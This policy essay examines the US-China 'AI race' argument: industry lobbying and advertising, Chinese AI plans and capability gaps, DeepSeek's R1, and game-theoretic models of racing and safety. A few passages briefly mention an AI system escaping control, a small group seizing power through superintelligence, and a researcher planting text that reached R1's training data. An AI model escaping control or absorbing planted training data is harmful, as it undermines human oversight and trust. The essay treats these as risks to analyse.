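AI companies train their models on large amounts of text, much of it copyrighted. American law allows some copying without the owner's consent under a doctrine called fair use, but in March 2025 the courts had not settled whether training qualifies. OpenAI had a direct stake in the answer because The New York Times and several authors were suing it.

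OpenAI argued that training is fair use because its models extract patterns from works and do not replicate them for the public. It said fair use was a large part of why America has so many AI start-ups. It also said there was "little doubt" that Chinese developers would have unfettered access to data, including copyrighted works, and that this would improve their models. If Chinese developers had that access and American companies lacked fair use, OpenAI argued, "the race for AI is effectively over" and America would lose. It therefore called fair use "a matter of national security". It wanted the government to monitor lawsuits and weigh in where necessary, and to keep "less innovative countries" from imposing their rules on American companies.

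OpenAI's premise that Chinese developers would have access to copyrighted text is plausible, although it supported this only by pointing to Beijing's backing for critical industries. Its conclusion that the US would lose the race is much weaker, because it compared free access with no access and left out paid licences. Licences would cost American developers money and take some time. Whether developers would also lose their lead depends on the price and the delay, and OpenAI estimated neither. It also did not say how much copyrighted text matters compared with advanced chips, which it wanted to keep from China in the same submission.

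OpenAI argued more convincingly a few pages earlier that if Chinese companies copy everything anyway, a strict American rule burdens American developers and does little to stop the copying. Authors might still prefer the strict rule, because American companies would have to pay them. OpenAI's argument would also apply to any country that ignores copyright, whether or not there was a race.

Google's request was broader in that it named privacy law as well as copyright among the rules that can "impede appropriate access to data". In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) wrote to the White House again, this time applying the argument to power supply, and called electricity "a strategic asset" that supported America's advantage in AI.

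### Advertisements and election money

On 21 January 2025, the day after Alexandr Wang attended Trump's inauguration, his company Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code below the text linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang had made a similar case to a House Armed Services subcommittee, telling it that China was spending three times more than the US on AI.

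Scale AI's $249 million agreement with the Defense Department dated from 2022, before the advertisement ran. The advertisement may have helped the company win later business, or may only have got Wang noticed by a new president. Palantir, which supplies AI to armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion in the years when its chief executive, Alex Karp, was telling people that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. But the Pentagon wanted AI in those years, and a supplier with a working product might have won the contracts without mentioning China.

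In 2025, American Edge ran Facebook and television advertisements telling Americans to "protect America's competitive edge". Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws that year, and other groups campaigned for it in similar language. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes a trade group leader who called the ban "important in the race against China" and a lobbyist who said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Advertisements for the ban warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand".

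The argument is also used to defend individual projects. Kevin O'Leary, a businessman and television personality, wants to build a 9-gigawatt data centre in Box Elder County, Utah, where many residents oppose it. According to Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, he told a CNN panel that anyone who wants China to take over should "just stop building data centers". But America could need many more data centres without needing this one in Box Elder County.

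The largest sums went into elections. In August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future raised over $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs, one to shape AI policy in California and one to back friendly candidates for state office.

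Build American AI, a non-profit with links to Leading the Future, used social media influencers. Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired in May 2026 that a marketing firm was offering them about $5,000 for a TikTok video. The influencers were to praise American AI first and later describe Chinese AI as a threat to jobs, privacy and children. One sample script ended "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!" *From dark money campaigns to official narratives*, an article in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper People's Daily, is the source for these details, but the original reporting was Lorenz's.

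Lorenz also found that some influencers did not disclose who was paying them. This matters more than the price because viewers who don't know a video is paid for have no reason to allow for the sponsor's interests, as they could with an advertisement that carries Scale AI's name.

Official records of political money show little about how much is spent on promoting the China argument. Federal law requires companies that lobby to report how much they spend each quarter and on which issues, but not which arguments they use. The total for OpenAI or Meta therefore combines lobbying that invokes China with all the company's other lobbying in Washington, and it leaves out most advertising. Super PACs have to name their donors, but non-profits usually don't.

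Election results are also a poor measure of whether the message about China wins votes. A super PAC can back candidates who were going to win anyway, and its advertisements need not mention AI or China. A better test would compare districts where voters heard the message with similar districts where they did not.

### The charge of serving Beijing

The race argument can make anyone who wants to slow American AI look like China's helper. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez faced this accusation in 2026. In March they introduced legislation for a moratorium on AI data centres, and Sanders also hosted a discussion on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists. Doug Kelly, who runs American Edge, said Chinese propagandists were conducting "a co-ordinated push to convince Americans to stop building data centers". He said American lawmakers who called for more regulation,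 such as Sanders, were "walking right into it".

In late June OpenAI published a report on Chinese influence operations in American debates about AI. Rosen (2026) describes the findings in *How China Is Meddling in America’s AI Debate*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute. One group of users in China had used OpenAI's models to write comments and make images claiming that data centres were raising families' electricity prices. Another group produced attacks on American tariffs, telling the model to include Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. OpenAI concluded that the operation had exploited existing worries. It found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity", meaning that the material had hardly spread.

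OpenAI depends on data centres, so it benefits when people associate opponents of data centres with Beijing. Outsiders also can't check what its users typed. But its statement that the operation failed is more credible because it runs against OpenAI's interest.

Rosen's account is inconsistent. He starts by calling China an "extraordinarily influential force" in the debate, but concedes near the end that its campaign "seems to have had little effect". He also writes that China is benefiting from the "unwitting assistance" of Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. The two introduced their legislation three months before OpenAI's report appeared, and none of the findings he cites connects them with the Chinese accounts.

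Common Dreams cites a spring 2026 Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. A few accounts with almost no audience cannot have produced opposition on that scale.

Beijing may well want Americans to build fewer data centres, but whether data centres raise electricity prices does not depend on who opposes them.

### The 2026 study

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the two Cambridge researchers who warned against race rhetoric in 2018, wrote *When the chips are down* (2026) with Liu, Hashim and Snell. The study traces the race argument from 2017 through advertisements, industry papers and testimony, notes what each speaker stood to gain, and compares the argument with Chinese policy documents and the views of China specialists. Liu's article in Transformer draws on the study.

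Liu identifies two networks that shaped US policy on China and AI. Under Biden, the people who shaped this policy were mostly worried about AGI. They included Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, the research groups CSET and RAND, and Dario Amodei. In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that a coalition of allied countries scale up AI quickly, restrict its rivals' access to chips and offer them a share of the benefits if they became democracies. Under Trump, a circle of investors and companies around Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and Peter Thiel took over. Two of Trump's senior technology appointees had worked at these companies, Sriram Krishnan as a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and Michael Kratsios as a managing director at Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman and Karp personally.

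The change of networks helps to explain why the same talk of a race accompanied such different policies, but it is weaker evidence that the talk persuaded anyone. An official who arrives from Andreessen Horowitz probably shares its outlook already, and a donation may gain the donor access whatever the donor says about China. A collection of cases in which people used the argument also lacks a comparison with similar requests made without it.

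Liu discloses a possible bias. Transformer's main funder, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), also supports the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. Hashim, Liu's co-author on the study, edits Transformer. The foundation concentrates on global catastrophic risks and might welcome an attack on the case for deregulation, so a sceptical reader can discount that attack somewhat. The foundation has also funded CSET and RAND, gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The criticism of the Biden-era network is harder to dismiss, since the foundation paid for part of that network.

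Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in an earlier paper, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concluding that the story of a US-China race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That may be a fair description of who tells the story, but Americans could still be right that a Chinese programme exists, and only evidence from China can settle that.

### Interest and influence

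Many people who don't run AI companies make the same claim. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told a hearing that the US must keep "a decisive lead in the AI race". According to AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, Dmitri Alperovitch, the founder of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, agreed that "we are in a race". Altman and Wang had a commercial interest in making the claim, but it could still be true.

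Anthropic asked for government testing that would cover its own models, while OpenAI's submission seems to contain nothing as inconvenient to OpenAI. This makes Anthropic's request somewhat easier to trust, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic was sincere, since its smaller competitors might find testing harder to afford.

The motives of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, are harder to judge. In a widely read 2024 essay, he wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund, which now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Critics can call this a conflict of interest, but a sincere believer would also invest this way. The fund's success would be little evidence for his claims about China, because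 it would profit from an American building boom even if no rival was close.

Gilad Abiri writes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the race argument survives because it is useful to companies, which want freedom from oversight, and to politicians, who want simple stories. This is a good explanation of why people keep repeating the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument changes anything.

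The amount companies spend is also weak evidence of the argument's influence, because they spend most when they expect to lose something. In 2025 they had advertisements, trade groups and a sympathetic White House behind them, but Congress did not pass the ten-year ban on state AI laws. The race argument may have won some votes for the ban, or none.

Companies can also repeat language that began with the government. OpenAI opened its submission with a line from Trump's January 2025 order about "America's global dominance" and later quoted Vice President Vance. The first sentence of Anthropic's submission was also about maintaining American dominance. Both companies were repeating the White House's recent message back to it, which makes it difficult to say who influenced whom.

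After the Action Plan came out, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* noted that many of its recommendations "reflect" what the company had asked for. The government had received more than ten thousand responses, so almost any plan would have matched at least one. Anthropic did not get everything it asked for, and it still listed strict export controls among the "crucial next steps". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* makes a similar observation about the previous administration, whose policy of adopting AI at home while restricting chips for China "ran parallel to" lobbying. Such overlap could mean that one caused the other, or that officials and companies had read the same reports about China.

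## Whether China is in the race the argument describes

Those reports about China may have been right. Checking them requires looking separately at what China's leaders are trying to do and how close Chinese developers are to American ones, because a country can pursue AGI while far behind, or come close to the best models without aiming for AGI.

### What Beijing's plans ask for

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, told all ministries and provincial governments to spread AI through the economy. Its *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), or AI+, covers crop breeding, factory design, medical diagnosis, elderly care and much else. The State Council wants the adoption of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Rebecca Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*,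 treats these targets as signals to officials and companies about where to put their effort.

AI+ does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer notes. The State Council did ask for better AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, but a country would need these whether it was pursuing AGI or trying to put AI in every factory and clinic. AI+ is an instruction to officials, so it is better evidence of priorities than a speech to foreigners, although a secret programme would not appear in it.

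The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026, mentions AGI in part of one sentence. *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, EUCLERA's English translation, promises to encourage work on agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". It also proposes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" in a box on brain science.

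In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Johanna Costigan points out that the Chinese term for AGI translates as "general-purpose" AI. The term describes a system's range of uses, whereas American definitions usually compare the system with people. The government's 2026 work report did not mention AGI. Costigan concludes that Beijing considers AGI worth exploring but not urgent.

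Others consider the half-sentence more significant. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces the interest to the 2017 plan, in which the State Council listed models and theory for "general artificial intelligence". If that counts as a mention of AGI, the 2026 clause is less of a turning point than it looks. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a forum post, notes that AGI got less than half a sentence in 140 pages and guesses that the planners don't understand what it would mean, though they may understand and doubt that it is near.

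The planners gave AGI half a sentence, but they gave AI+ a chapter and a box with six headings. They also called for "extraordinary measures" on chips to overcome American export controls, as Chan (2026) told Congress. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* finds that many of the plan's phrases on AI repeat the AI+ document almost word for word, and takes the brief treatment of AGI as a sign that Beijing is still thinking mostly of near-term uses.

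AI as a whole has become far more important to the planners. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another of DigiChina's specialists, counted 52 mentions of it, up from six in the 2021 plan. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, nevertheless called the new plan's tone "remarkably subdued" for a country whose AI industry was doing so well.

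### The case that China is not racing to AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race to superintelligence is largely American. He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, repeated the argument that September in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that likewise argues that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win" and that the existing race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States.

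Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that most of China's influential policy advisers regard today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and the two researchers found no sign of a huge state investment in it. They think the government mainly wants AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports. They also cite Chinese work on safety, including an AI law that the State Council had been preparing since 2023. Because that law was not yet in force, it is weaker evidence than the pattern of investment.

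Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its goals "five years from now". China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Electricity has no permanent winner, so the comparison suits ordinary competition much better than a race for a decisive advantage.

The best evidence on this side is that Beijing has not concentrated the country's computing power. Leaders who expected AGI soon, and expected it to come from training ever larger models, would be unlikely to leave their scarce chips scattered. In recent years Chinese local governments rushed to build data centres, often without regard to demand. The new plan calls for a national network to pool computing power, but Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China writes in DigiChina's collection that the network's purpose is to send work to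 underused data centres and stop the waste.

China's enthusiasm for robots is harder to interpret. Chan presents it as a sign that China is running races other than the one to AGI, and notes that robotics is a key target for a new $138 billion state venture capital fund. But several prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, believe that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. American Affairs describes a school of Chinese thought that sees robots and self-driving cars as the best path to AGI. Someone who holds this view could fund robots in order to reach AGI, but would still not be in the race that Washington imagines, which is to train larger language models on more chips.

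### The case that China means to overtake

Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to Trump, gave the opposing view at the same House hearing as Chan. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), he told members that China has "grand ambitions to overtake the United States by 2030" but lacks the capital, talent and chips to do so fairly, and therefore steals American AI technology.

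He cited the American intelligence agencies' March 2026 threat assessment as evidence of the ambition. According to the assessment, the Party hopes to dominate AI worldwide by 2030. The 2017 plan has the same deadline but a milder goal. The agencies may have secret evidence of a bigger ambition, or they may have interpreted the 2017 goal as Eric Schmidt did.

Mahmood warns that Beijing could take over the industry and pool its chips and researchers, though he does not claim that it already has a state AGI project. He sees early steps in this direction. The government has paid up to half the power costs of some large data centres, for instance, and has reportedly begun to give businesses vouchers for computing time. These are odd examples of a drive towards AGI. The vouchers spread computing power among many users, which fits AI+. Charles Sun of Yale writes in DigiChina's collection that the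 power subsidies go to data centres that install Chinese-made chips, which fits the wish to do without American suppliers.

Mahmood has stronger evidence about the armed forces. He cites CSET research that found China has sought AI for command, surveillance and targeting, including ways to detect American ships and submarines. Chan, who disagrees with him about much else, also told the committee that American technology must not support China's military.

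Several Chinese companies say they want AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, and Transformer adds the developer Zhipu AI. Founders in both China and the US have reasons to sound ambitious, so their spending deserves more weight than their statements. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

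Both camps tend to compare the Chinese government with American companies, but comparing the two governments makes the countries look more alike. Chorzempa found "striking similarities" between the Five-Year Plan and Trump's AI Action Plan. Both connect AI with strategic rivalry and call for faster development and wider use. The Chinese planners speak of "fierce international competition". There is also doubt about imminent AGI within the White House, where Sriram Krishnan called the idea "a distraction".

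China is in the race if that means ordinary economic and military competition, and its planners say so. Some Chinese companies are in the race to AGI, with far less money than their American rivals, but there is little public evidence that the state has joined them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that there is a race to AGI yet, despite what American companies say.

### How far behind

Chan put China's best models "several months or more" behind the American ones, which led in mathematics, programming and long tasks that a model performs on its own. Mahmood cited a more exact figure from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one index. Results on other measures range from a huge American lead to a Chinese lead.

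| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time by which the best Chinese models trail | 7 months on average since 2023 | Epoch AI, in Mahmood |
| The 28 highest-ranked language models, March 2026 | 7 are Chinese | Caixin |
| Computing power | All Chinese owners together have about a fifth of what Google has | Epoch AI, in Mahmood |
| Investment | Alibaba plans over $53 billion in three years; Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 | Chan |
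| Downloads from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | Chinese models lead | Chan |
| Cities with robotaxis | Over 20 in China, six in the US | DigiChina |

The table shows China only seven months behind, despite having so little computing power. This is partly because a follower needs less computing power than a leader. According to Mahmood, research experiments use most of the computing power at many leading developers. A follower can read the published results, or see what a rival's model can do, and skip many of the failed experiments. Chan adds that Chinese developers have worked hard on efficiency. Their models often use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. The developers have also benefited from smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation.

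Measuring the lag in months can also hide a growing gap in ability. Suppose the best American score rises by 10 points a year. A rival seven months behind trails by about six points. If progress doubles to 20 points a year and the lag stays at seven months, the rival trails by nearly 12. Reports that the gap had doubled and that it had not changed could both be accurate, depending on whether they measured it in points or months.

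China's seven places out of 28 in the count of models show that it has several strong developers, but all seven models could rank below the leading American ones. Conclusions drawn from test results also depend on what counts as a match. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that DeepSeek's V3 matched the Western frontier in late 2024, which is within the period that Epoch's seven-month average covers. These comparisons include only models that outsiders can test, so they leave out both sides' unreleased work.

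Downloads and robotaxis show how far the technology has spread. Chan reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have overtaken Meta's in popularity, and that Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for customer service. This spread should worry someone who believes the export version of the race argument, but it matters little to someone who fears that China will build AGI first. American companies still earn much more from their models, because Chinese developers give so many of theirs away.

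Mahmood takes the steady lag as evidence that Chinese developers copy American models. He argues that independent developers would be very unlikely to stay a few months behind for years, while copying would produce that pattern. But developers who learned from published research and worked with older chips might also stay a steady distance behind. Chan thinks distillation is of limited help, and points to Chinese research that American scientists recognise as original.

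If Mahmood is right, his evidence weakens the speed version of the argument. Chinese developers who progress by copying American companies can't easily overtake them, and they slow down when the American companies do. Suppose the American companies had a seven-month lead and stopped for six months, and Chinese progress fell to half its usual speed because there was less to copy. The Chinese developers would gain three months, and the American lead would shrink to four. If they didn't need to copy, it would shrink to one.

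The gap in computing power could matter more in future. Chan expected Huawei to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026 and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, to deliver 500,000, but he expected each chip to remain well behind Nvidia's. Developers may also struggle to use the chips. According to the *China Bulletin* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, DeepSeek reportedly ran into unstable performance, slow connections between chips and limited software when it turned to Huawei's chips.

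### What DeepSeek's R1 showed

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 did more than any statistic to convince Americans that the race was close. It showed that a Chinese company short of computing power could build a model near the frontier. DeepSeek also published the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use them.

R1 was near the frontier but still behind it, so it did not show that China had caught up. It also did not show a state project, since DeepSeek is a private company and Sun describes its open releases as a commercial bet that happened to suit the government. Beijing responded by pushing AI into more products and services, and within months Chinese companies were offering DeepSeek in everything from WeChat to air conditioners.

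Whether DeepSeek did it alone is disputed. In April 2025 the House Select Committee concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation of OpenAI's models to create R1. Mahmood repeats the charge and says the distillation was large in scale, citing as proof that V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, often identified itself as ChatGPT. But he also says that DeepSeek probably used only a few accounts and a few thousand samples at first, which seems small. By then the web was full of text copied from ChatGPT, and V3 could have learned the name from that text. In the same testimony Mahmood describes a Western researcher who planted text in public code repositories and later found that it had ended up in R1's training data, so DeepSeek evidently collected online text indiscriminately.

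R1 did little to settle policy. Within three months, David Sacks had used it to support the speed version of the argument, defending the end of Biden's AI order, and the House committee had used it to support the denial version, presenting DeepSeek as a company that was undermining export controls.

### A true argument and a self-fulfilling one

Some of the race argument is well supported. China is competing for markets and military advantage, and its best models are months behind the best American ones. Officials who act on this may be responding to the facts, and might have done the same without any lobbying. In that case, evidence that the argument influenced them would not show that anyone had misled them, and it would be hard to tell how much the lobbying had added.

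An advocate's response to new facts would help show whether evidence led her to the race argument. If it did, she should care whether China is seven months behind or three years, and whether it is trying to build AGI or adding chatbots to appliances such as air conditioners. If she argues for the same policy regardless, she is more likely using the race to justify a choice she has already made.

The claim that Beijing is racing to AGI has the least support of any part of the argument, but it could still become true. Rendall and colleagues note that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. Chips offer a precedent of sorts. Chan told Congress that the export controls of the first Trump administration and of 2022 and 2023 "sent shockwaves" through the Party and the state, and that Beijing responded with a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make its own chips. Paul Triolo of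 the Asia Society Policy Institute, also writing for DigiChina, finds that the new Five-Year Plan focuses much more on security than the previous one, which predated the strictest controls. In both cases, though, China was responding to what the United States did, not merely to what Americans said.

The evidence that talk alone has an effect is weaker. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is a single remark, and it concerns the debate in Beijing rather than any decision made there. A more serious sign would be Chinese leaders concentrating the country's chips in one or two laboratories. Washington would probably take that as proof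 that the race had been real, and only the timing, or Chinese records of the decision, could show whether American talk had helped to start the race.

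## What formal models of technology races predict

American talk could start a race only if it changed what a government believes about its rival, and if that belief then changed what the government does. Game theorists have studied the second step. In their models, each player chooses the action that is best for it given what it expects the others to do, so a false belief about a rival affects the player's choice as much as a true one.

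Real governments have acted on such mistakes. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, argue that this belief pushed the US into a risky build-up. By 1961 the US had 40 such missiles and had learned that the Soviets had four. It kept building anyway and had over 1,000 by 1965, so fear of being behind can't have been the only cause.

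The atomic bomb is another example of how a mistaken belief can start a programme that continues after the belief is gone. Albert Einstein later said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Yet the American project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing the war.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, and later models build on it. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

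A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader's choice follows from what the other team, the follower, would do:

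1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*.
2. By overtaking, the follower therefore gets a payoff of about *s* − *d*.
3. By letting the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and that success is worth 1 − *e* to the follower.
4. The follower stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

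The leader chooses the most safety it can have and still win, which is *s* = *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is more than 1.

| Lead (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*s*) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

In the first row, the follower could overtake only by cutting its safety to 0.1. It doesn't try, because it values a 10% chance of its own success no more than a 50% chance of success for a rival it dislikes. The units are arbitrary, and nobody knows what value of *d* corresponds to an American lead of several months.

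### What race talk would do in the model

Armstrong and colleagues assume in this version that both teams know the true lead, so applying it to mistaken beliefs is only an illustration. Suppose the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.8, but both teams think the lead is 0.2. The leader cuts its safety from 0.5 to 0.25, and the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. The leader gains nothing from the extra risk, because it would have won anyway. The result is the same if only the leader is mistaken, because once it has cut its safety to 0.25, the follower cannot overtake it even by dropping every precaution.

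Overestimating the lead is also harmful. If the lead is 0.2 but the leader thinks it is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and a follower who knows the true lead can win with a safety level just under 0.3. An accurate warning that China is close is therefore useful to Americans, but exaggerating how close it is is dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity, but step 3 depends only on the follower's. If the US is ahead, the result depends on how bad an American victory looks to Beijing, and a White House plan that promises "global dominance" is unlikely to make it look better. American speeches about the horror of a Chinese victory don't change the result by themselves.

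The model partly supports the denial version of the race argument. If chip controls widen the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and enmity stays at 0.8, the probability of disaster falls from 75% to 50%. But the controls may also make China more hostile. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the probability stays at 50%.

The model gives much less support to the speed version of the argument. The lead in the model is a lead in capability, measured before precautions slow either team down. Dropping a safety rule lowers *s*, which makes disaster more likely, and does not increase that lead. An opponent of regulation could reply that many rules add no safety, or that faster permits for power stations increase capability without reducing precautions. Both replies may be right, but they have to be justified separately for each rule.

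Another difficulty for both versions is that *d* measures the gap between the two best teams, whatever country they come from. If the leading American company's closest rival is also American, holding China back leaves *d* unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and sharing technology to reduce the danger. But sharing technology with the follower could also shrink the lead, and they don't work out which effect would be larger.

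### Luck and secrecy

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. Teams that discover they are close in capability cut their precautions. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give a zero probability of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The probability is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities.

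In that model the better score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. They let a team's chance of winning depend on its lead in score and on a number, *m*, that they call decisiveness:

P(team 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score))

A team with a lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time if *m* is 5 and 99% of the time if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues found, in which safety equals *d*/*e*.

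A decisive race is usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then greatly improves the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. When rivals can see each other's capabilities, they take more care over safety if they are far apart and less if they are close. When capabilities are secret, a state that suspects it is weak takes risks. In one simulation, openness was safer when decisiveness (*m*) was below about 6, and secrecy was safer above that. Publishing accurate comparisons of American and Chinese models might therefore make a race safer while the route to AGI is uncertain, but more dangerous near the end.

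Telling officials that AGI is close and that the way to build it is known amounts to telling them that *m* is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add risk. They also point out that states are unlikely to cut many corners to build a better fighter jet, because they lose little by coming second. In ordinary economic competition, *e* would be similarly small and the race much less dangerous.

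A wider lead may not always make a race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a moderately hostile follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same model also shows risk growing with the gap when enmity is high. Presumably a state that is far behind and dreads its rival's victory has little to lose by using the risky technology. This is a problem for the denial version of the argument, whose supporters tend to regard China as a bitter enemy.

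### Racing because the other side will

A simpler game shows how a belief can make itself true. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes the choice between racing to superintelligence and holding back as a "trust dilemma", with these illustrative payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

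If the US expects China to hold back, it gets a payoff of 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If it expects China to race, it gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. China faces the same choice, so each side races only if it expects the other to. The two stable outcomes are that both hold back or both race.

Rendall and colleagues warn that a mistaken belief in a race can start a real one. Suppose both governments are holding back, but officials in Washington wrongly come to believe that Beijing is racing, so they start to race. Beijing notices and races too, because it now does better by racing. Anyone who examines the two countries later will find a real race and may never learn that it began with a mistake.

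How easily this happens depends on the payoffs. With the numbers in the table, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. To start a race, a speaker would have to convince the US government that China was almost certain to race. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the government should hold back only if it thought China was more likely than not to do the same, so much weaker rhetoric would be enough.

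Many people instead think of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, finds this structure in the common argument that if we don't build it, they will. The game in the table would become a prisoner's dilemma if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2. The US would then race even if it were sure that China had stopped, so claims about Chinese intentions would be irrelevant. An official who says that America must race *because* China is racing is therefore describing a trust dilemma, and a believable Chinese promise to stop ought to change the official's mind.

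Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a trust dilemma because the prospect of a decisive advantage makes racing more dangerous as well as more tempting. A rival might attack before the leader gained that advantage. A system that could defeat any army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the few people who controlled it could seize power at home. They also give an example that favours racing. Suppose the US sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build one.

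*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), compares what a country thinks it would gain by being first with the risks it sees in hurrying. Countries are more likely to accelerate if the gain looks larger. If the risks look larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND (Root, 2026), also accounts for dangers that build up over time and finds that they too could create conditions for cooperation.

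### When pausing pays

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma as regions of one model. Two states each choose either to race to superintelligence, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause, which carries none. The most important quantity is *C*, which measures how bad losing control would be relative to the benefit of a safe win. If *C* is 2, losing control would be twice as bad as winning safely would be good.

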